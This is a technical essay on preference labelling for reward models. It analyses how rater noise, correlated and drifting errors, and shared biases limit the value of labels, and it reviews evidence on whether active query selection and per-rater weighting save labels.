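The estimated weight on factual accuracy may barely change. If the more accurate response is the shorter one in about half of the pairs, Ben's preference for shorter responses raises the estimate in those pairs and lowers it in the others. These effects nearly cancel, so his labels count almost fully toward estimating that weight. They wouldn't cancel if accurate responses tended to be longer, or if Ben also had an unusual attitude to accuracy.

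Correlated errors affect the estimated reward gap for a single pair even less. If five raters each judge the pair once, m is 1 for that pair, and each rater's habits enter the average only once.

Noonan found a similar contrast in a collection of documents. The same 1,000 rows, drawn as whole documents, were about as informative as 217 independent rows for estimating the median score and 621 for the 95th percentile. Rows from the same document often fell on the same side of the median, but this tendency was much weaker at the 95th percentile.

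The ceiling also depends on which quantity is being calculated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) studies a method that tests experts on questions with known answers, much as developers test raters with hidden items. If the correlation between questions is at least 0.25, then however many questions are asked, they are worth no more than about 15 independent ones. For a simple average, the limit at a correlation of 0.25 would be 1/0.25, or 4. Correlation reduces the calibration score's effective number of questions less because the score depends only on which of a few ranges each true value falls into.

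An error in every label can be harmless for some purposes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports training a reward model on HelpSteer2 after corrupting the graded labels in two ways. Shifting the labels systematically along the scale barely changed the model's accuracy in choosing the better response, while replacing half of them at random cut accuracy on one benchmark from 0.843 to 0.757. The systematic shift changed how strong the preferences looked, but apparently did little to change which response scored higher. A shift that favoured longer responses would have had a different effect, because it would have changed the order of many pairs.

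### A standard that moves

Drift makes old labels less informative about what a rater thinks now. A simple illustrative model, not based on rating data, gives the size of the loss. In this model, the weight Ana gives to length changes between labels by a random step with standard deviation τ, and each label measures her current weight with random noise of standard deviation σ. Uto's model of severity has the same structure, but the step occurs once a day.

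Let V be the variance of the developer's error about Ana's current weight, so that 1/V is the precision of the estimate. Each new label adds 1/σ² to the precision. The next step of drift adds τ² to the variance, which lowers the precision by about τ²/V². At first V is large, so the labels add more than drift removes. As V shrinks, the loss from drift grows, until the two balance:

1/σ² = τ²/V², which gives V = στ

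Without drift, an average of k labels would have variance σ²/k. Setting this equal to στ gives k = σ/τ. However long Ana works, the developer's estimate of her current weight is never more precise than an estimate from about σ/τ labels by an unchanging rater. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.02, the limit is 50 labels.

To reach even that limit, the developer has to discount old labels. The best weighting reduces a label's influence by about 2 percent each time a new label arrives, so the influence halves after about 35 new labels. If the developer instead weights 2,500 labels equally, drift adds about τ² × 2,500/3, or 0.33, to the variance. The average then estimates Ana's current weight no more accurately than three fresh labels would.

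Under drift, quadrupling the number of labels also no longer halves the typical error, as it usually would. The error levels off at √(στ), which is 0.14 here, and halving that level requires drift steps a quarter as large.

Adding raters helps most if they drift independently. Forty such raters, each like Ana, would estimate their average current weight as precisely as 2,000 (40 × 50) labels without drift. If all 40 drifted together, perhaps because they shared a supervisor, each round of 40 labels would act like one label with its noise divided by √40, and the limit would be √40 × 50, or about 316 labels.

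These limits may be too pessimistic for monitored projects. With τ = 0.02, a rater's weight typically moves by 1 over 2,500 labels, as much as the noise in a single label. Palermo found almost no average change in the accuracy of school-test raters who received regular feedback. If τ were 0.002, one rater's labels would be worth up to 500. The right value probably also varies between people. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), which tracks raters through a sequence of odours, lets the size of momentary biases differ between raters.

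A random walk also has no tendency to return to any particular level. If Ana's standard wandered but kept returning to the same level, her old labels would keep some of their value. They would keep nearly all of it if the developer wanted her average standard over the whole project, because the early labels would then measure part of that average.

### A bias that everyone shares

Adding raters doesn't remove an error that all of them make. Suppose each label equals the truth plus a shared bias b and some independent noise with variance σ². The average of n labels is off by b plus the average noise. Squaring this and taking the expected value gives

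mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

The cross term disappears because the noise has mean zero. As n grows, σ²/n goes to zero and the mean squared error approaches b². If the noise is correlated, the effective sample size replaces n, but the limit is the same.

In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration of strained raters, the shift from 50–50 to 53–47 is a bias of 0.03. A single label has a variance of about 0.25, so bias and chance contribute equally to the mean squared error at about 280 labels. With 100,000 independent labels, the typical error is still 3 percentage points, but the calculated standard error is only 0.16 points, so the developer would confidently reject the true value of 50 percent. More labels would increase this misplaced confidence. The developer couldn't detect the bias from the labels alone, because raters who really preferred the response 53 percent of the time would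 produce the same data.

Length is the best-documented candidate for a shared bias. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical questions, the winning responses were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with safety ratings. *JudgmentBench* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of length in legal writing. Researchers regenerated the worse response in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, then had returning annotators judge the new pairs. They estimate that length accounted for about 66 percent of the better responses' original advantage above chance. If a better response had won 80 percent of comparisons, for example, about 20 of the 30 points above an even split would be linked to its length.

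That estimate depends on an assumption about how length and quality combine, and regenerating a response may change more than its length. Some preference for length may also be justified, because a good legal answer often has to cover exceptions. Only the part of that preference that the developer wouldn't endorse counts as b.

Whether an error is a fixed bias or a correlation also depends on whom the developer recruits. If one contractor trains all its raters to favour long answers, their shared habit sets a minimum error for any developer who hires only that contractor. A developer who hires several contractors with different habits can average out some of the error, but the number of contractors then limits the effective sample size. In another example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in five groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. If each rater gives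 one label, the labels are equivalent to about 48 independent ones, and adding raters to the five groups could not raise that number above 50.

The table matches each failed assumption to its effect on the bounds:

| Assumption that fails | Example | What replaces the bound | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater has the same error rate | Careful and careless raters with independent slips | The same formula with a higher error rate or less information per label | Larger constant |
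| Repeating a query gives a fresh error | A rater with a settled but wrong answer | A ranking with a largest error of order log n and a total error of order n | Floor |
| One rater's labels are independent | Ben's taste for short answers | n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) effective labels, and never more than R/ρ | Smaller sample, with a floor if no new raters join |
| A rater's standard stays the same | Ana's changing view of length | About σ/τ effective labels per rater for the current standard | Smaller sample, with a floor while drift continues |
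| Errors average to zero across raters | A whole pool that favours long responses | Mean squared error of b² + σ²/n | Floor at b² |

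## Whether choosing informative queries saves labels in practice

Many of the lowest query counts in the theory come from active selection, in which an algorithm chooses each query based on earlier answers. A typical system starts with a reward model trained on a few labels and a large pool of unlabelled pairs. It scores every pair by how much a label should teach the model, sends the top pairs to raters, retrains on their answers and repeats the process on the remaining pairs. The natural comparison is random selection, which draws pairs at random from the same pool.

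The score can measure uncertainty about the next label or uncertainty about the reward. Suppose a developer keeps four versions of the reward model, all of which fit the labels so far:

| Pair | Chance of a label for A in each version | Uncertainty about the label (bits) | Expected information about the reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar greetings | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| A short answer and a long one | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
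| A correct answer and a false one | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.29 | 0 |

The last column is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the four predictions. Choosing pairs by entropy alone treats the greetings and the short and long answers as equally useful, although all four versions already predict a tie between the greetings. Choosing by expected information picks the short and long answers, where a label would rule out some of the versions.

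Near ties can still take up many queries under a more careful rule, such as the greedy method of Zhao and Jun, which picks the pair whose confidence interval extends furthest past zero. With an estimated gap of 0.1 and a margin of error of 0.5, the interval extends 0.4 past zero. With a gap of 2 and a margin of 1.5, it stops 0.5 short, so the method does not pick that pair even though its margin of error is three times as large. This makes sense for predicting the winner of every pair, but less sense for training a good language model, because picking the wrong side of a near tie lowers the reward only slightly.

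### Harder pairs for raters

The Bradley-Terry model predicts more contradictory answers on close pairs, so theory already accounts for some of the difficulty of labeling them. Active selection saves fewer labels than theory suggests if raters do worse on these pairs than the model predicts, or if their errors on them are all biased in the same direction.

Shared habits matter most when the reward gap is small. Suppose every rater has a preference for length that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the longer response. If the longer response is better by 3 on the same scale, its share of the labels rises only from 95 to 97 percent. If it is worse by 0.2, its share rises from 45 to 57 percent, and it wrongly appears to be the better response. Further queries on that pair would only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong answer. Random selection has the same problem but uses fewer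 labels on that pair.

Close pairs also take longer to judge. For *dopanim*, a dataset of animal photographs, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) recorded how long twenty people took to label each of about 10,500 pictures of 15 species, many of which are easy to confuse. They then simulated active selection, starting with 100 random pictures and adding 100 at a time. Choosing the pictures about which the model was least certain gave higher accuracy than random choice for the same number of labels, but people had taken almost a second longer on average to label those pictures.

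An extra second matters more for quick labels than for slow ones. If a typical label took five seconds, active selection would have to save at least 17 percent of the labels to save any time. Comparing two long answers takes much longer than identifying an animal, and nobody knows whether the delay grows in proportion. The simulation also trained the model on the correct species instead of the labels people gave, so it accounted for the extra time but not for any extra labeling errors.

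Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, provide evidence on errors. They paid crowd workers to sort 3,000 news articles by topic, 3,000 consumer complaints by product and 3,000 film plots by genre. Nine or ten workers labelled each set, and they could decline to label a text. The team then replayed these labels to a text classifier under eight selection methods. Their counts give the share of queries that returned a correct label:

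| Texts | Chosen at random | Chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 57% | 50% |

Each figure is based on roughly 600 queries, so a single five-point difference could be due to chance. But all three differences are in the same direction, and together they are fairly good evidence that the texts the classifier was uncertain about were also hard for people.

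All ten workers mislabelled 89 of the 3,000 news articles, including one about traders' pessimism over the dollar. Nine workers filed it under business and one under sports, but the official category was world news. Business seems at least as reasonable as the official category. An algorithm that kept requesting labels for such an article would get the same "error" each time.

### A tenfold saving with a simulated rater

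The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on up to 200,000 comparisons. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A reward model with 100 slightly different final sections then predicted the winner of every possible pair, and the algorithm requested a label for the pair on which those predictions varied most. It updated both models after every 64 labels.

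This method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of standard offline training on 200,000 labels. Offline training collects all its labels on responses from the original model, before any updates.

The labels for these pairs came from a simulated rater rather than people. The rater was a larger reward model that Google had based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It gave each response a reward, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference into a probability of preferring one over the other, and drew a fresh random choice with that probability. Researchers have good reason to simulate raters, because online training needs labels on responses that the model has only just written, which no stored dataset can supply, and paying people to repeat the experiment for every variant of an algorithm would be very expensive.

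The simulated rater makes random mistakes, but it never tires and its standard never changes. Its labels also contain no lasting disagreement, because they all come from a single reward function. That function may have learned preferences shared by the people who produced its training data, such as a liking for long answers. The experiment couldn't detect these preferences, because the same simulated rater also scored the finished models.

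The result still shows that ordinary random noise does not prevent a large saving. The learner also made good use of labels from a rater more complex than itself, since the simulated rater is a much larger model. Unlike the sorting algorithms, the method did not depend on fresh answers to a repeated query, because each prompt produced only one query. Slips that were equally common on all pairs would raise the number of labels both methods need and might leave the ratio between them about the same.

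Selecting pairs by disagreement between models can also steer raters away from pointless near ties. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The models' predictions disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral." People would probably find the second pair easier to judge, because the answers differ in meaning.

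Lasting differences between raters could still limit the benefit of choosing better pairs. With the 40 raters in the earlier example, where labels from the same rater had a correlation of 0.01, 20,000 labels would be worth about 3,340 independent ones, and 200,000 would be worth about 3,920. The limit for these raters is 4,000, and better pairs can't raise it if each label still reflects its rater's habits to the same degree.

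### The projection to a thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training. They fitted this curve to the win rates of each method, where the win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the new model's response to the original model's:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method, with b setting how quickly the win rate approaches 1. The efficient method's b must be about 2.2 times that of offline training for its advantage to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million.

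The thousandfold figure assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. A small error in b would greatly change the projected gain over that range, so even with the simulated rater, this figure is much weaker evidence than the tenfold one. It is more doubtful still for real raters, whose persistent or shared errors would create a floor that the curve lacks.

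### Online training and exploration

The tenfold figure combines the effects of two changes, online training and exploration. Online training keeps updating the language model, so raters always compare its latest responses. Exploration means choosing which two of the 16 responses raters compare. Only exploration is active selection, and a developer could use online training without it.

Asghari and colleagues compared online training with and without exploration. The version without exploration also drew 16 responses per prompt but picked two at random. In their plots, its results fall between those of offline training and exploration, and they conclude that online training and exploration each bring enormous gains. But they give no separate figure for either, so the tenfold saving can't be credited to active selection alone. They put the gains in earlier work on active selection at two to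 five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

Earlier online training algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that reinforces each response. Some of the label savings over older systems may therefore come from more stable training rather than from the choice of queries or the raters.

### No clear gain with AI judges

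*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection, both with online training. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train four language models of up to seven billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. AI judges, from a small reward model to GPT-5, supplied the labels. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and with GPT-5-mini as the judge it did worse than random selection for one of the models. It also made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

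Human fatigue, drift and disagreement can't explain this failure, because no humans took part. The selection rule is a more likely cause. It first chose the prompts with the most varied language model responses, then the pairs with the largest estimated reward gaps. It therefore avoided near ties, and under the Bradley-Terry model a label on a pair with a large reward gap usually provides little information. The result is good evidence against this rule but weak evidence against choosing pairs by expected information, which Oh and colleagues did not test.

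Direct preference optimization may be another cause. Asghari and colleagues tried training without a separate reward model and found that it could not compete with their online method.

Active selection did help Gemma-2B keep its general abilities. When the model trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its score on general ability tests fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the average hardly changed. Stronger models showed much smaller differences, so this benefit may matter mainly for models that are already fragile.

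### Replacing simulated labels with human ones

A more direct test of the effect of raters would hold the task and algorithm fixed and change only the source of the labels. Zhou and Biyik (2026) came close to this in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Their queries were pairs of short clips from simulated robot tasks, such as walking or twirling a pen, and they chose the pairs by expected information. They compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, each with a budget of 60 queries.

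With simulated labels, of which roughly 5 to 15 percent were wrong, active selection significantly beat random selection for three of the five methods. With labels from crowd workers, it did not beat random selection for any of the five, and all of them predicted the labels poorly.

Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a model of one person's reward can't represent. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The workers may also have made more mistakes, or judged the clips by criteria the reward model couldn't easily learn. The crowd test was also less likely to detect a small gain, because it used five random starts per task while the main simulated test used 12.

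Their other results show that a gain can disappear even without human raters. With simulated labels, choosing pairs by entropy or by disagreement between models no longer helped the two most accurate methods.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, found that none of four active selection rules reliably beat random selection, whether the labels came from people or language models. They trained four text classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Each classifier started with 30 labelled comments and acquired labels for 500 more, chosen either at random or by one of the rules. Crowd workers supplied the labels in some runs, and GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5 in others. The results gave no sign that human labels made active selection less useful.

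Selection by entropy came closest. Its final advantage, averaged over the four classifiers on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.016 with human labels, 0.002 with GPT-5.2's and 0.005 with Qwen3.5's. These differences are too small to show that human labels help active selection. But if human noise were the usual reason active selection fails, the advantage should have been larger with the AI labels.

This task was hard for people, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.43 to 0.49, so noise in their labels could well have hurt the results. But active selection may have had little room to help, because an AI model had already removed comments that weren't about immigration and the team had raised the share of hostile comments. A good selection rule would help more in a raw pool, where most comments are irrelevant.

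### Mixed and positive results with human labels

Totakura and colleagues' results depended on whether the method allowed for mistaken labels. On the news articles, selection by entropy performed poorly and differed significantly from random selection at all four budgets. On the complaints, they write that every method beat random selection, but the difference between entropy and random selection was not significant in their own test.

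Buying several labels for each chosen text worked better. This method added about four texts per round, while random selection added about 19 for the same money. On the film plots, 74 percent of its final labels were right, compared with 57 percent under random selection, and it produced the most accurate classifier. It also significantly beat random selection on the complaints. Active selection can therefore work with error-prone people if the developer spends part of the saving on checking their answers.

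In the same study, when the team replaced the workers on the news articles with ten machine-learning models, most selection methods stopped improving the classifier or made it worse. The models had learned from the same initial texts as the classifier, so their labels gave it little new information. Simulated raters can therefore make active selection look worse than it would with people, as well as better.

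Zhao and Jun report a clearer success on real preference datasets. Their methods consistently improved on existing ones, both in reward model accuracy and when the reward model was used to pick the best of several responses. This is evidence that a rule that favors near ties can work with labels from people. But a test on an existing dataset can only use answers that raters have already given, usually one per pair. It can't show how people would respond to a long run of close pairs, or whether asking them about the same pair again would produce the fresh errors that the theory requires.

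### How much of the gap comes from raters

If raters were the main reason that active selection disappoints, it should work with simulated or AI labels and fail with human ones. The results don't follow that pattern:

| Study | Source of labels | Result compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | One simulated rater | Better, by an unstated amount |
| Zhou and Biyik | Simulated rater | Better for three of five methods |
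| Zhou and Biyik | Crowd workers | Better for none of five methods |
| Oh and colleagues | AI judges | No consistent gain |
| Hakimi and colleagues | AI models | No reliable gain |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Crowd workers | No reliable gain |
| Totakura and colleagues | Crowd workers | Mixed, and better with several labels per text |

Only Zhou and Biyik's experiment shows a gain that disappeared when people replaced a simulation. The choice of selection rule and how well random selection performs under online training probably explain at least as much of the gap as raters do.

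A rough calculation suggests that random errors and slower answers could cancel the modest gains reported in most of this literature, but not a gain as large as the one in the DeepMind simulation. If accuracy on a choice between two responses fell from 71 to 66.5 percent, as it did for news articles chosen by entropy, the majority formula would require about 60 percent more labels. If each label also took 20 percent longer, reaching the same certainty would take raters nearly twice as long. A method that halved the number of labels would then save almost no time, but one that cut it tenfold would still save about 80 percent. The calculation leaves out errors that all raters share, which more labels can't fix.

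These tests with human labels also don't measure how selection affects the raters. In all of them, people had labelled the items before the algorithm chose among them, so no rater spent a long session on only the pairs that were hardest for the model.

An inexpensive first experiment would mix selected and random pairs in one shuffled list and have the same raters judge it twice, some days apart. This would show whether raters contradict themselves on selected pairs more often than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and how much longer they take to judge those pairs than random ones.

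Measuring the full effect of real raters on the savings from active selection would need a live experiment. A developer would randomly assign raters to label either actively selected or random pairs, for the same hours, and train a model online from each group's labels. Other raters would judge a test set of randomly chosen pairs. The developer would then fit a simulated rater to the human labels and repeat both versions of the experiment with its answers. If selection cut the number of labels needed for a given accuracy fivefold with the simulated rater but only twofold with people, real raters would have reduced the savings factor by a factor of 2.5.

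Both groups should also judge some identical pairs at the start and end of each session. If the group with selected pairs became less consistent on these shared pairs than the other group, steady hard comparisons would be tiring people faster. If the two groups stayed equally consistent, the loss would more likely come from the selected pairs, and giving raters easier work in between would not recover it.

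## Modelling noise rater by rater

Labels usually come with a record of who gave them, so a developer can give careful raters more weight than careless ones. When raters differ greatly in reliability, this can cut the number of labels needed severalfold. In a pool of similarly good raters it saves almost no labels, and it can do harm if the model treats unusual preferences as mistakes.

### From one error rate to one per rater

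In the simplest noise model, all raters are equally accurate, so every label counts the same and the best verdict on a pair is the majority vote.

A richer model gives each rater a separate accuracy p, which in this section means the chance of a correct label, not of an error. If the developer knew these accuracies, the best rule would be to weight each rater's vote by log(p/(1 − p)). A rater with 90 percent accuracy gets a weight of 2.2, one with 80 percent gets 1.4, and one who guesses gets 0. A 90 percent rater therefore outvotes one 80 percent rater but is outvoted by two who agree with each other.

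In practice the developer knows neither the raters' accuracies nor the right answers, but an estimate of either helps to estimate the other. Dawid and Skene built a method on this idea in 1979, for patients whom several clinicians had classified. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) describes the method as a loop with two steps. The first estimates each rater's accuracy from the current beliefs about the answers, and the second updates those beliefs using the estimated accuracies. The steps repeat until the estimates settle.

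Suppose Ana, Ben and a third rater, Cal, judge the same ten pairs, and either response is equally likely to be better. All three agree on five pairs. Of the other five, Ben is outvoted on two, Cal on two and Ana on one. Measured against the majority verdicts, Ana is right on 9 of the 10 pairs, and Ben and Cal on 8 each.

On the pair where Ana dissents, the odds that she is right are now 9 / (4 × 4), or 0.56, which is a probability of 36 percent. In the next round that pair therefore counts as 0.36 of a correct answer for Ana and 0.64 for each of the others. The accuracies change, and with them the odds:

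| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Cal's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right where she dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 52% |
| Settled | 0.95 | 0.72 | 72% |

Where Ana disagrees with the majority, the loop ends up choosing her label. She matches each of the others on 7 pairs out of 10, while they match each other on only 6. If all errors are independent, the best explanation is that Ana is the most accurate of the three. This pattern would be convincing across hundreds of pairs, but here it rests on a difference of one pair.

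Dawid and Skene's full model also allows for raters who err more often in one direction. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true answer. Suppose Cal flags 60 percent of harmful responses and 2 percent of harmless ones. A flag from Cal multiplies the odds of harm by 0.60/0.02, or 30. No flag multiplies them by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41, which is much weaker evidence. A single accuracy figure would treat Cal's two labels as equally strong evidence.

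The loop is sensitive to its starting point, so Karger and colleagues designed a variant that converges from random starting weights. No version can distinguish a crowd that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong, because the same labels would be equally likely if every correct answer were flipped and each rater's accuracy changed from p to 1 − p. Karger and colleagues therefore assume that raters are, on average, right more often than not. They note that this holds automatically if the "right" answer is defined as the one most of the crowd would give.

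### What a rater's name is worth

The gain from all this depends on how much raters differ. Karger and colleagues measure the quality of a crowd by

q = E[(2p − 1)²]

which is the average of (2p − 1)² over raters. The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. They prove that order log(1/ε)/q labels per item are enough to bring the error rate down to ε, as long as each rater judges enough items. In the worst case no method can do better, except by a constant factor. Majority voting needs order log(1/ε)/q² labels in the worst case.

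To see where the difference comes from, count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. A label from a rater with accuracy p then has mean s = 2p − 1 and variance 1 − s², which is close to 1 if s is small. If rater j's label has weight w_j, the total has mean Σw_j s_j and variance of about Σw_j². The reliability of the verdict depends on the mean squared, divided by the variance:

strength of the vote = (Σ w_j s_j)² / Σ w_j²

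With n labels from randomly chosen raters, equal weights give n(E[s])². The best weights are proportional to s, and they give nE[s²], which is nq. The number of labels needed for a given certainty is inversely proportional to the strength per label, so knowing each rater's accuracy reduces it by a factor of

E[s²] / (E[s])² = 1 + Var(2p − 1) / (E[2p − 1])²

If all raters are equally accurate, the variance is zero and names are worth nothing.

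| Pool of raters | Average of 2p − 1 | q | Labels needed without names, divided by labels needed with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% always right, 70% guessing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Half right 80% of the time, half guessing | 0.30 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| Half right 80% of the time, half 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Half right 90% of the time, half 80% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.02 |

The pool of perfect raters and guessers is the worst case for majority voting. Its average of 2p − 1 equals q, so the strength of a majority vote is proportional to q². The last pool is closer to what a developer gets after a screening test, and its saving is only about 2 percent.

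The formula assumes weak signals, so it understates the saving when some raters are very accurate. If 30 percent of raters are perfect, the rest guess, and each item gets 11 labels, a developer who knows which raters are perfect can go wrong only on the 2 percent of items labelled entirely by guessers. Half of the resulting guesses are right, so the error rate is 1 percent. A majority vote would need almost 60 labels per item to do as well. For the screened pool, the saving calculated without the approximation is still only about 6 percent when the target error rate is very low.

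A developer can't tell from q alone which situation applies. Karger and colleagues had 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk look at 50 sets of three colours and judge which of two was more similar to the third. They estimated q at about 0.175. That figure would fit both a crowd in which 17.5 percent were always right and the rest guessed, and one in which everybody was right 71 percent of the time. By the formula, recording who gave each label would cut the number of labels needed nearly sixfold in the first crowd and not at all in the second.

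Weighting raters also needs a minimum of overlap, because the developer has to learn the accuracies from the same labels. Karger and colleagues found that it beats majority voting only if

(labels per item − 1) × (items per rater − 1) × q² > 1

Below this threshold, extra rounds of their algorithm made the answers worse, and they saw similar behaviour in other methods, including Dawid and Skene's. For the colour judgments, the formula predicted a benefit starting at about 5 labels per item, but the benefit appeared only at about 8.

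If each item gets a single label, as in many preference datasets, no two raters judge the same item, so agreement can't reveal who is reliable, however many items each rater judges. A reward model can get around this by predicting how a rater should have judged a pair that nobody else judged. But a rater who often contradicts the predictions will then look unreliable, even when the predictions are wrong.

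### Rationality in the Bradley-Terry model

Dawid and Skene's model gives a rater the same accuracy on easy and hard items, so a rater who happened to get the hard ones looks careless. The Bradley-Terry model already makes errors more common on close pairs. To let raters differ, researchers add a rationality parameter β for each one:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

A rater with a β of 0 guesses at random, and one with a very large β almost always picks the response with the higher reward. When the rewards differ by 1, a rater picks the better response 62 percent of the time with a β of 0.5, 73 percent with a β of 1, and 95 percent with a β of 3. Doubling every β and halving every reward would leave these predictions unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting one rater's β to 1.

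"Rationality" is a misleading name for β, because a high β means only that a rater's choices closely follow the reward function that the model assumes everyone shares. If most raters prefer long answers, Ben's taste for short ones would give him a low β, and the model would treat him much like someone who clicks at random.

### Choosing whom to ask

With a β for each rater, an algorithm can choose which rater to ask as well as which pair to show. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less rational rater can be more informative than the one with the highest β. If response A is slightly better than B, a perfectly rational rater always picks A, so the answers show which response is better but not by how much. A less rational rater sometimes picks B, which indicates that the gap is small.

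The formula for the information that one label gives about the size of the gap is β²P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the rater picks the better response:

| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

At a gap of 3, a label from the rater with a β of 1 carries about 40 times as much information as one from the rater with a β of 3. For a given gap, a label carries the most information when β times the gap is about 2.4. The best rater for measuring a gap therefore picks the better response about 92 percent of the time, whatever the gap is.

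Barnett and colleagues tested the idea on simulated restaurant recommendations. They used 21 raters with β values from 0 to 4, and in each of 100 steps their algorithm chose the rater whose answer would, in expectation, most improve its estimates. This worked better than always asking the most rational rater or asking a random one. The algorithm started with highly rational raters to determine which features of a restaurant were good or bad, then moved to less rational ones to determine how much each feature mattered.

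The result depends heavily on errors becoming rarer as the gap grows, at exactly the rate the formula gives. If a rater's attention lapses on 8 percent of pairs regardless of the gap, the lapses contain no information about the gap's size. An algorithm that treated them as Bradley-Terry errors would estimate all large gaps to be about the same size. Barnett and colleagues also assume that the algorithm is given every β in advance, that β never changes, and that all raters share one reward function.

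*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also considers when to ask and what an answer costs. In its main simulation, a system recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. At each step, the system either makes a recommendation or asks one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. The version that could choose which professor to ask earned more reward than the version given a professor at random, which typically failed to identify the best conference.

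But the three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first guesses, and the second picks the more relevant kind of paper at most 52 percent of the time in the paper's example, so choosing a professor at random wastes about two queries in three. This resembles the pool of perfect raters and guessers, and is weak evidence about a screened workforce. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the second professor can sometimes be more informative than the third, because errors reveal the size of a gap. By the information formula, however, measuring a gap to within a point would take about 40,000 of the second professor's answers, and each simulation lasted only 1,000 steps.

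Choosing raters is possible only if they can be identified and will come back. Karger and colleagues assume that neither is true, because workers on Mechanical Turk come and go, choose their own tasks and can open new accounts. They prove that in this setting, choosing each new worker's items based on earlier answers gives no significant improvement in the worst case. They conclude that developers cannot benefit fully from adaptive methods without a reliable reputation system for workers. A company that employs the same labelling staff for months can already identify its raters and judge them by their past work, as such a system would allow.

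When workers are anonymous, adapting the assignment can still help in special cases. If some workers always answer correctly and the rest guess, a developer can give the same 20 yes-or-no items to one new worker after another until two of them agree on every item. Two guessers would agree on all 20 about once in a million tries. If 30 percent of workers are perfect, finding two of them takes fewer than seven workers on average. Karger and colleagues point out that this method is useless if no worker is perfect.

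Adaptive methods can help more when items differ in difficulty. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, analyse other researchers' extension of Dawid and Skene's model, in which even a perfectly careful rater may label an ambiguous item either way. They show that assigning more workers to the hard items gives a significant gain under this model, even if no worker ever returns.

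One mix of items in their paper shows how large the gain could be. Careful raters would give the majority answer 90 percent of the time on 40 percent of the items, 80 percent of the time on another 40 percent, and 60 percent of the time on the rest. The number of labels an item needs is roughly proportional to 1/(2a − 1)², where a is this rate of agreement, so the three groups need 1.6, 2.8 and 25 units. Giving every item enough labels for the hardest group takes 25 units per item, while matching the number to the difficulty takes 6.7 on average. Most of those labels still go to the items on which careful raters are most evenly divided, where the answer may matter least.

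Selecting raters also lowers the maximum effective sample size, an effect that none of these models includes. If any two errors by the same rater have a correlation of 0.01, sending all queries to the best 10 of 40 raters reduces that maximum from 4,000 to 1,000.

### Accuracy that varies by topic

A rater may be reliable on cooking but not on tax law. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each rater a separate β for each type of prompt. Its algorithm chooses the pair and rater that together most increase the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the region of plausible reward weights as fast as possible. The paper proves that the most rational rater isn't always the most informative in this setting either.

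Simulations with 20 raters and five types of prompt tested the effect of each choice separately. After 1,000 labels, the average error in the reward weights was 3.30 when the algorithm chose both pairs and raters at random. Choosing only the raters reduced it to 2.16, choosing only the pairs to 1.48, and choosing both to 1.25. The choice of pairs mattered more than the choice of raters, even though the raters differed widely, with β values from 0 to 2.

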